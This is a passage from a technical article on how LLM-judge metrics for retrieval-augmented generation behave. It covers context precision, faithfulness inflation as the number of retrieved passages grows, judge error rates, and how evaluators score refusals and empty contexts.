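How a developer's software combines passages can also affect the score. *Optimizing Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Electrical Engineering* (Alawadhi and Abbas, 2025) used the rank-weighted formula to grade nine configurations of a system that answers questions about circuit breakers, with 31 questions and the top ten passages for each. Six configurations scored exactly 1.0000 for Context Precision, although their context recall ranged from 0.58 to 0.77. If the ten passages were graded separately, a perfect score would mean that no irrelevant passage ranked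 above a relevant one for any of the 31 questions.

Two of the other scores, 0.9677 and 0.9355, equal 30/31 and 29/31, as they would if the judge gave one yes-or-no verdict per question. The formula produces such a verdict if the software passes the judge all ten passages as a single text. The remaining score, 0.9697, does not fit this pattern. Alawadhi and Abbas took the perfect scores as a sign of flawless retrieval, but they may only show that each context contained something relevant.

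### What happens when the judge is too generous

The example so far assumes a judge that always recognises relevance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured how often judges overrate a passage, giving it a higher relevance label than a human assessor did. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on passages from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC Deep Learning, a public search evaluation with human labels from 0 to 3.

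When the models had to choose between relevant and not relevant, they overrated 19% to 45% of all passages and underrated 2% to 11%. On the four-point scale, they overrated 45% to 67%. Most of these errors were mild. The models often called an irrelevant passage somewhat relevant but seldom gave it the top grade. Their confidence did not help identify the errors. On the 2019 passages, for instance, Gemma's average confidence was 0.989 when it wrongly accepted a passage and 0.987 when it rightly accepted one.

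The percentages are shares of all the passages, including relevant ones, which a yes-or-no judge cannot overrate. For a growing context, the share of irrelevant passages that the judge accepts is more useful, and we can calculate it from the kappa values in the same results. Those values imply that the assessors found about 27% of the 2019 passages and 15% of the 2020 passages relevant. The models therefore accepted between 22% and 52% of the irrelevant passages, depending on the model and the year.

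Part of this comes from different thresholds for relevance. TREC counts a passage as irrelevant if it is related to the question but does not answer it, while a model choosing between only two labels may call that passage relevant. Yu and colleagues found less overrating when they converted the four-point labels to yes or no at TREC's cutoff than when they asked for a yes or no directly.

A larger model was not clearly stricter. In Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics*, the TruLens judge, running on GPT-4o, correctly marked 87% of the relevant passages in a sample from later TREC rounds. But only 51% of the passages it marked as relevant were relevant, even though it was prompted to be "critical and strict". With the reported kappa of 0.48, these figures imply that it marked roughly 30% of the irrelevant passages as relevant.

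Suppose a judge grades passages one at a time, accepts every relevant passage, and accepts each irrelevant one with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Suppose also that it calls a context sufficient once it has accepted two passages. The table shows the correct average for questions A and B, followed by the average we would expect this judge to report.

| Score | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
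|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant share | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.17 → 0.42 | 0.30 → 0.51 | 0.20 → 0.44 |
| Presence | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.50 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Sufficiency | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.88 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

The measured relevant share still falls as k grows, but it levels off near 0.3, the judge's error rate, when it should approach zero. A developer relying on this measurement would underestimate how much irrelevant text a large context contains.

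Presence and sufficiency have the opposite problem and rise too early. Each extra passage gives the judge another chance to make a mistake, and marking one irrelevant passage as relevant is enough for it to report presence. If the collection had no relevant passage for a question, this judge would still wrongly report presence in 30% of cases at k = 1 and in 97% at k = 10 (1 − 0.7^10).

A judge's mistake can raise or lower rank-weighted precision, depending on the rank of the misjudged passage. At k = 10, the correct score for question A is 0.75. If the judge wrongly marks the passage at rank 2 as relevant, the score rises to 0.92, but if it wrongly marks the one at rank 10 as relevant, the score drops to 0.60. Irrelevant passages at the end of the list leave the score unchanged only if the judge marks them as irrelevant.

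Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and a judge that reads the whole context at once makes one decision instead of ten. The calculation shows the direction of the effect, but measuring its size for such a judge would require a separate test. Yu and colleagues had models grade one passage at a time or compare two, but never judge a whole context.

Their other experiments do show which passages a judge is likely to overrate. They took passages that both the assessors and the model had labelled irrelevant and inserted one sentence at the start. When that sentence was the question, Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. When it was a meaningless sentence containing the question's words, some models still raised their labels, though Qwen mostly did not. A sentence that answered the question in different words usually got only a 1 or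 a 2. Summaries also got lower labels than the original passages, and padded versions of weak passages got higher ones. A search that ranks passages by their resemblance to the question will tend to fill a large context with the kinds of passages these judges overrated.

The study used one family of prompts and no model above 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current frontier models may accept fewer irrelevant passages. Es and colleagues also found that ChatGPT had particular difficulty selecting the crucial sentences from longer contexts. They tested their original context relevance score by comparing a Wikipedia introduction with a version that had loosely related sentences added. The score matched human annotators' choice of the more relevant context in 70% of the pairs, compared with 95% agreement for faithfulness.

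### Whether to reward focus or completeness

Even with a perfect judge, a developer would still have to decide which of these quantities to aim for. Es and colleagues wanted a context with as little irrelevant information as possible, because long contexts cost more to process and they cited evidence that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long input. TruLens' *RAG Triad* adds that a model could incorporate irrelevant text into a false answer. DeepEval accepts that a context can therefore score low even when it contains the right passage, and recommends a smaller k as one remedy.

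Splunk's *Context relevance*, part of the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, recommends the reverse. Its score measures whether the passages together contain enough information to answer the question in full, so a low score may mean that k is too small. The argument is that a model cannot make up for evidence it never received. Kim and colleagues also argue this, but exempt questions that a model can answer from memory.

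In the two-question example, the two recommendations lead to opposite results. At k = 3, the relevant share is 0.17 and sufficiency is 0, so both tools would report a problem. Cutting k to 1 raises the share to 0.50 but leaves both questions without a complete answer. Raising k to 10 supplies all the evidence but barely changes the share. A developer who tuned k on the relevant share alone would choose the worse system here. Sufficiency has the opposite weakness. It never penalizes a context for being too large, so putting the entire collection into the prompt would earn a perfect score.

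Completeness matters more than focus when the answer has to rest on the documents, because an answer can't be fully supported if some of the evidence is missing. How much focus matters depends on what the extra text costs and how easily the particular model gets distracted. In the 2WikiMultiHopQA test by Lahmy and Yozevitch, accuracy rose by 20 points even though the added passages were mostly irrelevant, so on those questions missing evidence hurt accuracy more than irrelevant text did. Splunk reads its sufficiency score together with a separate precision score. It suggests filtering, reranking or a lower k when the context is complete but noisy, and a broader search when it is clean but incomplete.

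The original Ragas prompt tells the judge to return "Insufficient Information" if it finds no relevant sentences or decides that the context cannot answer the question. A judge that followed this literally would extract nothing from an incomplete context, so that context would score 0 however focused it was. Questions A and B would average 0 at k = 1 and k = 3, and 0.20 at k = 5 and k = 10. Context relevance would therefore rise as the context grew, even though it is designed to penalise irrelevant text.

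## Why a larger context makes an answer easier to support

With a perfect judge, an extra passage can help a claim pass the faithfulness check but never hurt it. Guo and colleagues called this effect inflation. Simple probability shows how large it can be, and why a rise in the score does not by itself mean the judge has made mistakes.

### The chance that some passage supports a claim

Take one claim that stays the same whatever the context is, and suppose that each passage supports it with probability p, independently of the other passages. One passage fails to support the claim with probability 1 − p, and all k passages fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one passage supports it is therefore

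S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each passage independently has a probability p = 0.10 of supporting the answer, the chance that at least one does is 0.10 for one passage, 0.27 for three, 0.65 for ten and 0.77 for fourteen. In the HotpotQA comparison, Basic RAG gave the model three passages, and Adaptive-k gave it about fourteen when the index contained near-duplicates. Going from one passage to fourteen raises the chance of support almost eightfold, even though the search is no better and the expected share of supporting passages stays at 10%.

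Ragas averages its verdicts over the claims, so its expected score equals S(k) if every claim has the same p. ARES gives one verdict on the whole answer, which passes only if every claim does. An answer with three independent claims passes with probability S(k)³, which is 0.02 at k = 3 and 0.46 at k = 14.

The value of p depends on the claim as well as the search. Far more passages about Einstein support the claim that he was a physicist than the claim that he was born in Ulm. A system that writes general statements can therefore score well even with a small context.

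Real passages are not independent, which usually makes the curve flatter. A search engine also puts its best candidates first, so p falls with rank. Suppose the first passage supports the claim with probability 0.50, the second with probability 0.25, and each later passage with half the probability of the one before. The chance of support is then 0.50 at k = 1, 0.67 at k = 3 and 0.71 at k = 10, and it barely changes after that. Over the same range, the expected share of supporting passages falls from 0.50 to 0.10, so precision falls as support rises even when the search and the judge both work correctly.

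Duplicates also flatten the curve, because copies of a passage all support the same claims. If fourteen passages contain only five distinct texts, the exponent in the formula is 5, and with p = 0.10 the chance of support is 0.41 instead of 0.77. Partial copies are common in practice. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a web collection whose passages are ten-sentence windows, starting every five sentences. Most sentences in the collection therefore appear in two passages.

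Claims also differ in p. Suppose half of the claims have p = 0.20 and the collection contains no support for the other half. The average is still 0.10 at k = 1, but it reaches only 0.45 at k = 10 and cannot exceed 0.50.

The HotpotQA scores rise more slowly than the independent model predicts. Basic RAG's faithfulness of 0.44 with three passages corresponds to p = 0.18. With that value, the model predicts 0.81 for the 8.6 passages that Adaptive-k used on the clean questions, but Adaptive-k scored 0.63. The comparison is rough because each system wrote its own answers.

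The formula also assumes that the claim does not depend on the context, but a retrieval-augmented system writes its answer from the context. If the system restates its only passage, the claim is supported at k = 1 whatever the value of p. The formula is more useful for claims that the language model adds from memory, and for tests in which the answer stays fixed while the context grows.

Some claims need two passages. Suppose each passage supplies the first fact with probability 0.10 and the second fact with probability 0.10, and never supplies both. To find the chance that the context contains both facts, subtract from 1 the chance that the first is missing and the chance that the second is missing. Then add back the chance that both are missing, which the subtraction counted twice:

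S₂(k) = 1 − 2(0.9)^k + (0.8)^k.

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage needed, p = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| One passage needed, p halves at each rank | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Two passages needed | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

When k rises from 3 to 10, the chance of support grows 2.4-fold for a claim that needs one passage and more than sevenfold for a claim that needs two. The chance grows faster for the second claim because the number of possible pairs of passages grows roughly with the square of k. Adding a few passages to a small context can therefore raise the score a lot on questions that combine two pages.

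### Three sources of the rise

Suppose that at k = 3 a judge rejects the claim that Einstein was born in Ulm, but at k = 10 the judge accepts it. The simplest explanation is that the extra passages include the gold passage that names the town. In that case, the faithfulness score rose because recall improved.

Another possibility is that a passage outside the gold set does support the claim. An article about Ulm might list Einstein among the people born there, even though the annotators marked only a passage from his biography. The same can happen when annotators mark only one of two overlapping windows that both contain the supporting sentence. Retrieval precision counts such passages as irrelevant, so it understates the quality of the evidence, while the faithfulness score is right. Guo and colleagues identified gold passages by page title, so retrieving any other page that stated the needed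 fact lowered a system's precision.

The remaining possibility is false support. One of the new passages might mention that Einstein's father had a business in Ulm, and the judge might accept this as evidence that Einstein was born there. Let q be the probability that the judge wrongly accepts a passage that does not support the claim. If the judge checks k such passages separately and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

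E(k) = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each passage has an independent error rate of q = 0.02, the chance of at least one error is 0.06 at k = 3 passages, 0.18 at k = 10 and 0.25 at k = 14.

False support changes the verdict only if the context contains no real support, because otherwise the claim should pass anyway. If the judge never overlooks real support, the expected score is S(k) + (1 − S(k)) × E(k), where the second term is due to error. The table shows both terms for q = 0.02.

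| | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.10 at every rank: real support | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| p = 0.10 at every rank: added by error | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| p halves at each rank: real support | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| p halves at each rank: added by error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| No support in the collection: added by error | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

When new passages keep adding real support, error accounts for little of the rise in the score. In the first case, the score rises by 0.51 between k = 3 and k = 14, and 0.50 of that is real. Once the search runs out of useful passages, error accounts for most of the rise. In the ranked case, real support grows by less than 0.001 between k = 10 and k = 14, while the part due to error grows by about 0.02. If the faithfulness score for a fixed answer keeps rising after recall has levelled off, the rise is therefore suspicious unless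 passages outside the gold set explain it. Claims with no support anywhere in the collection are the most exposed to this error, and they are the claims a faithfulness check most needs to catch.

The value q = 0.02 is only an illustration, and measured rates can be higher. Thakur and colleagues studied the TREC 2024 RAG Track, a public evaluation of retrieval-augmented systems. GPT-4o and a trained human assessor each rated whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an answer. The humans judged 6,742 of these pairs from scratch and found no support in 35%. GPT-4o rated 17% of those unsupported pairs as fully supported and another 44% as partially supported. Where the humans had found at least partial support, GPT-4o found none in only about 6% of pairs.

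Some of these disagreements were human mistakes. A second human reviewed a sample of them without that bias and, for the pairs judged from scratch, agreed with GPT-4o in 51% and with the first human in 31%. If the first human was right in 31% of the cases where GPT-4o saw full support and the human saw none, q would be about 0.05. Over ten passages checked separately, the chance of at least one false finding of support would be 0.42. The rate for a typical irrelevant passage should be lower, because the answering system had chosen to cite these passages and they probably resembled the claim more closely.

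Thakur and colleagues also report that GPT-4o sometimes gave partial credit when a passage shared only a theme with the sentence, and sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and accepted the whole. In one kind of error, it treated police and security specialists as the same. The human assessors, by contrast, sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage and reported no support, although the passages were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long.

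A stronger judge can also lean towards accepting answers. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, reached a balanced accuracy of 84% (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful answers). It flagged too few unsupported statements overall, so it tended to err by accepting them.

### One passage at a time or the whole context

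The formula for E(k) applies directly only when the judge checks passages one by one and a single yes is enough for the claim to pass. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) adapts Ragas to check each claim against one document at a time, because its documents include videos and the judge could not process several at once. Separate checks work badly for claims that combine evidence. If the town and the date in "born in Ulm on 14 March 1879" come from different passages, the correct verdict on each passage is no, however many passages the context contains.

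Ragas normally joins the passages and has the judge give one verdict per claim. This lets the judge combine evidence, but the formula is then only an analogy because there is a single decision per claim. A longer text contains more sentences that resemble the claim, and the judge may wrongly accept one of them as support. But it can also compare passages and distinguish one that names the birthplace from one that only mentions the father's business, so the number of false acceptances may grow more slowly than the formula predicts.

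Other methods show the judge only the passages that the answer cites. Martin and colleagues describe two, ALCE and ARGUE. ALCE joins the passages a sentence cites and tests whether together they support it, then removes them one at a time to find unnecessary citations. ARGUE tests the sentence against each citation separately. In the 2024 TREC track, the judge saw only the first cited passage, even though a sentence could cite up to twenty. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes the same pairing of a sentence with a cited document, with human assessors and the open model GPT-OSS 120B as judges.

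Under these methods, a passage that the answer does not cite cannot raise the score, so context size matters only if it changes the answer or its citations. Thakur and colleagues also tried showing GPT-4o several cited passages at once and had the impression that it did better with one, though they give no figures. Martin and colleagues object to judging whole sentences this way because a sentence that draws on several sources loses marks even when each part has support, which rewards short sentences with one fact each.

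*ORION Grounded in Context* (2025) describes a compromise in which a program searches the source separately for each statement and shows the judge only the chunks it finds. The judge's k is therefore independent of the answering model's. The paper acknowledges that if the judge's k is too small, the supporting chunk may be missing and the judge will reject a true claim.

### What irrelevant text does to a judge

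*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how a judge's errors change when only the text it sees changes. Part of the study used RAGTruth, a collection of answers from retrieval-augmented systems in which human annotators marked the errors. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the faults in each answer three times, and a program pooled all the complaints. Missing a marked error counts as false support, because the judge has in effect accepted an unsupported statement. A complaint about an answer that has no errors is a false accusation.

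| Text shown with the answer | Marked errors missed | False accusations per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 12.4 |
| A different item's source | 23.9% | 20.9 |
| The true source | 7.7% | 7.5 |

In the second row, the wrong source was about as long as the true one and came from the same type of task. The judge flagged problems far more often with it, and some of the extra problems it flagged happened to be real errors. A faithfulness score from this judge would probably have gone down, which is evidence against the idea that any additional text makes a judge more generous.

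Kumar and colleagues then kept the true source in place and added irrelevant documents. The judge found 92.3% of errors with no added documents, 90.3% with two, 88.7% with five and 87.3% with ten. This is inflation in the strict sense, since the judge accepted more errors although the evidence had not changed. The effect was small. Under the passage-by-passage formula, if each irrelevant document independently had a 2% chance of hiding an error the judge would otherwise have found, ten documents would have reduced the share found to 75% (0.923 × 0.98^10 = 0.754). The observed drop corresponds to about 0.6% per document.

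Documents from unrelated items are easier to dismiss than the passages a search engine ranks just below the relevant ones, so a real search could cause more false support. Pooling three attempts also gives the judge more chances to catch each error. The counts depend on a small language model's decisions about whether a complaint refers to a marked error. In a larger run scored with a stricter rule based on quoted words, the judge did not catch a larger share of errors when it had the source, so the gap between the first and last rows is uncertain. RAGTruth also contains only short texts. Its longest document is 2,632 tokens, according to *Fast and Faithful* (2026).

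Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that short irrelevant notes had little effect on a different kind of judge, which decides whether a user's request is safe.

In another test, on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues removed text instead of adding it. When they kept only the three source sentences closest to each claim (11% of the source), the judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, and its false accusations rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When they kept everything except those sentences, the judge found 87.0% of the errors, and its false accusations nearly tripled. The judge's performance depended mainly on the few sentences that bore on each claim, and the main effect of removing them was more false accusations. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint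 reduced false accusations from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and it still found almost as many errors.

Giving a judge the right text can have different effects on how often it rejects supported claims and how often it accepts unsupported ones. On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a set of human-labelled claims with source documents, Gemini wrongly rejected 43% of the supported claims without a document and 15% with one. The reported balanced accuracies imply that it also accepted fewer of the unsupported claims, about 26% compared with 42%. On news summaries, the judge wrongly rejected 80% of the correct sentences without the article and 31% with it, but the share of incorrect sentences it accepted rose from 7% to about 16%. A faithfulness score for those summaries would have risen mainly because the judge recognised more real support, and partly because it accepted more errors.

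### Longer contexts and missed support

A judge can also overlook real support in a long context. To include this in the calculation, let a be the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects and f the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. The expected score is

S(1 − a) + (1 − S)f.

Suppose a larger context raises real support from 0.67 to 0.71 but also raises a from 0.10 to 0.20, while f stays at 0.10. The score falls from 0.64 to 0.60 even though more of the claims have support, so finding more evidence does not guarantee a higher score.

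*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge of whole answers, and its results give both false support and false accusation rates. The researchers built TRIVIA+, a benchmark with contexts of up to 94,000 characters, and had up to six people label each sentence of the answers. They also ran the judge on two older collections with shorter contexts. The false support rates below follow directly from the reported share of unfaithful answers that the judge caught. The false accusation rates are calculated from that share and the judge's precision and accuracy.

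| Collection | Average context (characters) | False support | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions only | 1,300 | 14% | 20% |
| Dolly | 3,100 | 35% | 27% |
| TRIVIA+ | 9,300 | 18% | 29% |

Both kinds of error were common, and false support did not rise steadily with length. The collections differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so the table cannot isolate the effect of length. Chen and colleagues also tried to include more unfaithful answers in TRIVIA+ by selecting questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference.

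On TRIVIA+, Claude was scored as a judge using F1, which combines the share of unfaithful answers it caught with the share of answers it flagged that were in fact unfaithful. Its F1 was 0.712 for contexts under 1,000 characters, 0.722 for those between 1,000 and 5,000, and 0.621 for longer ones. Five other detection methods also did worse on the longest contexts, some by more than 0.20. Because F1 combines both kinds of error, it doesn't show whether the judge became more lenient or more severe. F1 also depends on how many answers in each group were unfaithful, so part of the drop may not be due to length.

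Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, varied the prompt length while keeping the evidence fixed. They asked five open models whether a claim was supported or refuted by its gold evidence, and padded the prompt to 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens with text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. Accuracy was generally lower with the two longest prompts than with the shortest, although the two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,096 tokens and partly recovered at longer lengths.

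Accuracy also depended on where the evidence appeared in the prompt, and was highest when the evidence was near the beginning or end. When it was four-fifths of the way through, Llama-3.1-70B was right on 83% of claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVEROUS at 2,048 tokens but only 70% at 8,192. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, and Qwen3-32B was the most stable of the five tested.

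Bernardelle and colleagues report accuracy for the padded prompts, which again combines both kinds of error. Their results without any evidence suggest which kind may be more common. When Llama-3.1-70B was given only the claim, it recognised 91% of the false FEVEROUS claims but just 34% of the true ones. If it misses the evidence in a long prompt and responds the same way, its errors will mostly be rejections of supported claims, and the faithfulness score will fall. On HOVER, another of the datasets, Qwen2.5-7B was instead more inclined to accept claims it had no evidence for.

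Longer contexts can also help a judge if the extra text contains evidence, which the padding used by Bernardelle and colleagues could not. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) reports that allowing more context raised the benefit from evidence on FEVEROUS by 3.8 points for a Qwen model and 3.1 for a Llama model. The effect on the scientific claims in SciFact was unclear, since the uncertainty ranges for both models included zero. One reason for the difference is that the same increase in tokens preserved different amounts of material in each dataset.

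At much greater lengths, some judges stop giving verdicts. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect errors in summaries of novels, and their performance tended to fall as the text grew. At the 64k and 100k settings, some open models repeated themselves or wrote a new summary instead of judging the one they were given. The benchmark counts those outputs as wrong verdicts. If a judge failed in a similar way during a faithfulness check, the score could fall, or the software might drop those answers and change the average in either direction.

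These experiments do not support a single correction for context size, but length alone is unlikely to have severely reduced accuracy in the HotpotQA comparison. Even Adaptive-k's inputs on the clean questions, at about 1,100 tokens, were about half as long as Bernardelle and colleagues' shortest prompt.

### Whether the rise is an error

The higher scores given to large contexts may be correct even if the probability argument holds. If a passage supports the answer, the answer is faithful to its context, and a judge would be wrong to mark it down. A birth certificate is just as good as evidence of a birthplace when it is in a folder with nine unrelated papers. The unrelated papers do make the folder harder to search, and this is reflected in lower retrieval precision.

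A large enough context could support almost any claim the collection can support, so every system would get a high faithfulness score. That is a good reason not to use faithfulness to compare searches. The verdicts on individual claims would still be correct, because each of those claims would have evidence in the context, even if the search had done nothing to select it.

The part of the rise that comes from false support is inflation. The number of passages and their precision cannot show how large that part is, because S(k) also rises with k when every verdict is correct. A score that records only whether support exists should rise when a larger context adds support that was missing.

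## How refusals and empty contexts move the faithfulness score

A system that finds too little evidence can decline to answer. "I don't know" contains no factual claim to check, so the faithfulness formula gives 0/0 and the evaluator has to decide what score to give a refusal. That choice affects any comparison between small and large contexts, because context size affects how often a system refuses.

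### Context and the refusal rate

A larger context can justifiably reduce refusals by including a gold passage that lets the model answer, but it can also reduce them by including passages that are merely on topic. In a test on legal questions, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) removed the supporting passages and supplied ten others. Models refused 95% of the time when the ten were random, but 74% to 77% of the time when any of three common search methods had picked them. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that had no information about the answer with pages that gave only its general category. The small model Qwen2.5-7B refused 83.8% of questions with the uninformative pages and 55.3% with the category pages, and many of the extra answers were wrong.

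Going from no context to some context can raise the refusal rate. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that the patients' records did not state, so refusing was always correct. GPT-4o-mini refused 69% of the questions with no record, 90% with only the last visit, and 70% with the full history. All four models refused most often with only the last visit.

### One set of answers, three scores

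Suppose a system is asked 100 questions. With a small context, it refuses 40, and 54 of its 60 answers are fully supported. With a large context, it refuses 10, and 72 of its 90 answers are fully supported. For simplicity, each answer counts as either faithful or not.

| Value of a refusal | Small context | Large context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Left out of the average | 0.90 | 0.80 |

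The large context scores higher under one rule and lower under the other two. Suppose the original 60 answers and their verdicts stay the same, and the large context replaces 30 refusals with answers, 18 of them supported. If refusals are worth 0, the total score rises by 18. If refusals are worth 1, the total falls by 12, because the system loses 30 points for refusals and gains 18 for supported answers. If refusals are left out, the average falls because only 60% of the new answers are supported, even though none of the old answers got worse.

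If a refusal earns a credit of c, the small context scores 0.54 + 0.40c and the large one scores 0.72 + 0.10c. The scores are equal at c = 0.6, which is the support rate of the new answers. At any higher credit, the small context scores higher.

Scoring refusals as 0 measures how often a user gets a supported answer, while leaving them out measures how far a user can rely on the answers the system does give. Scoring them as 1 measures only how often the system avoids unsupported answers, so a system that always refuses gets a perfect score.

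Another option is to penalize unsupported answers. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. If we score support instead of correctness, the large context in the example would still score higher, 0.54 to 0.48, but by much less than under the 0 rule.

### How evaluators treat refusals in practice

Ragas can penalise an answer for admitting that information is missing. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) used it to grade 20 answers to questions that the context only partly covered, excluding pure refusals. Every answer scored below 1, including five that the author had judged free of unsupported additions. Ragas counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* instead recommends not counting statements of inability as claims. An answer that consists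 only of such a statement then has no claims to score, so it needs a separate rule. An ARES-style judge can fail a refusal, although refusals explain only part of SEAL-RAG's low score in the HotpotQA comparison.

With some scorers, whether a refusal earns credit depends on the context. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, found that a scorer for LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, could give credit for refusing when the gold answer did not appear word for word in the context. A system could therefore earn credit for refusing even when the context contained the evidence in other words. *Eywa* added a score that gives 0 for refusing an answerable question. Under the original rule, refusals would tend to earn credit less often as the context grows, because a larger context is more likely to contain the answer's exact wording.

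*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts a refusal as correct only if the search failed to find the gold evidence. It reports accuracy separately for questions with and without that evidence, which shows when a system does well on only one kind. One model trained with an earlier method, TrustAlign, correctly refused 97% of the HotpotQA questions that lacked the evidence but correctly answered only 11% of those that had it.

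But the two groups change with k. When Zhao and colleagues raised k from 3 to 6 with an embedding-based search, their own model's accuracy on questions with the evidence fell from 91.6% to 89.2%, yet its overall accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.2%. Judging from the reported percentages, the number of questions with the evidence grew from 296 to 409 out of 500. That increase alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 87%, so it accounts for the whole improvement.

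The mix of questions can also change a ranking when k stays the same. *MARO* (2026) tested systems on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, ten of them unanswerable. On the 90 answerable questions, two configurations scored about 0.10 higher than a third that had strict instructions to refuse. Over all 100 questions, they scored 0.037 and 0.010 lower than the strict configuration, because it earned full credit for clean refusals on the unanswerable ones. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, so the ten unanswerable questions erased the lead but may not have reversed it.

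The strict configuration also refused 18 or 19 answerable questions in each run. In about half of those cases, the context contained at least one gold passage, which *MARO* treats as a sign that the instruction was too strict. But all the gold passages were present in only one case per run, so some of the other refusals may have been reasonable. Refusals were also difficult to identify. On 80 responses to unanswerable questions, the judge model agreed with a human in only 45 cases about whether the system had refused, while a set of fixed rules agreed with the human in 67.

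### Support and non-contradiction

Tools also differ in how they score claims that the context neither supports nor contradicts. Ragas counts them as unfaithful, while DeepEval counts them as faithful by default, although the FAQ in DeepEval's documentation describes the score as rewarding only supported claims.

The earlier answer that Einstein was born in Ulm scored 2/3 for support when the context did not name the town, but it would score 1 for non-contradiction. With an empty context, it would score 0 for support and 1 for non-contradiction. The false answer that he was born in Barcelona would also score 1 for non-contradiction with an empty context, because there is no passage to contradict it.

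Adding context also moves scores in opposite directions under the definitions. If each passage supports the earlier fixed claim with probability 0.10 and contradicts it with probability 0.01, the expected non-contradiction score with a perfect judge is 0.99^k for k passages.

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Non-contradiction | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

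The non-contradiction score falls because each extra passage may conflict with the claim. If a "faithfulness" score falls as k grows, it may therefore be a non-contradiction score, and the drop doesn't necessarily mean the answers have less support.

*Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, by the developer eyanpen, describes a real case in which a system wrote a detailed answer about setting up a data session on a 5G network, although its context contained little more than tables of contents from technical standards. The judge marked all 20 claims "idk", meaning the context had no information about them, and the answer scored 1.00. An optional setting, `penalize_ambiguous_claims`, counts such claims as failures and would have given 0.00. But the setting can be too harsh. In another answer, the judge marked a reasonable summary "idk" because no passage stated it directly.

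Changing DeepEval's judge can also change the score's definition. When Jev, a separate judging model, does all the grading, it again answers three questions: whether the context supports every claim (which counts double), whether it contradicts none, and how much of the answer is grounded in it. If the context neither supports nor contradicts any of an answer's claims, the answer would score 0.25, assuming Jev answered correctly and with certainty, compared with 1.00 under the default method.

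### A near-perfect score without any documents

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured what DeepEval reports when there is no context. They took 250 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and searched 40,181 passages drawn from research abstracts. They compared five search strategies, each supplying ten chunks:

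- Dense search ranks chunks by embedding similarity alone.
- Hybrid search combines that ranking with a keyword search.
- Reranking takes 30 candidates from the dense search and rescores them with a model that reads the question and the chunk together.
- Multi-query search runs three rephrasings of the question and merges the results.
- Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) favours chunks that differ from those already chosen.

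A sixth condition supplied no chunks. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers and also acted as DeepEval's judge.

| Strategy | Contextual precision | Contextual recall | Faithfulness | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.695 |
| Hybrid | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.696 |
| Reranking | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 |
| Multi-query | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 | 0.680 |
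| MMR | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 | 0.658 |
| No context | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The system with no documents had the highest faithfulness score, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.965 to 0.990, while the highest interval among the other five systems ends at 0.922. Bal and Puhan call the result a measurement artefact because DeepEval checks for contradictions, and an empty context contains nothing for an answer to contradict. Elsewhere they define an answer as faithful if the context supports every claim in it, but under that definition any factual claim made without documents should fail.

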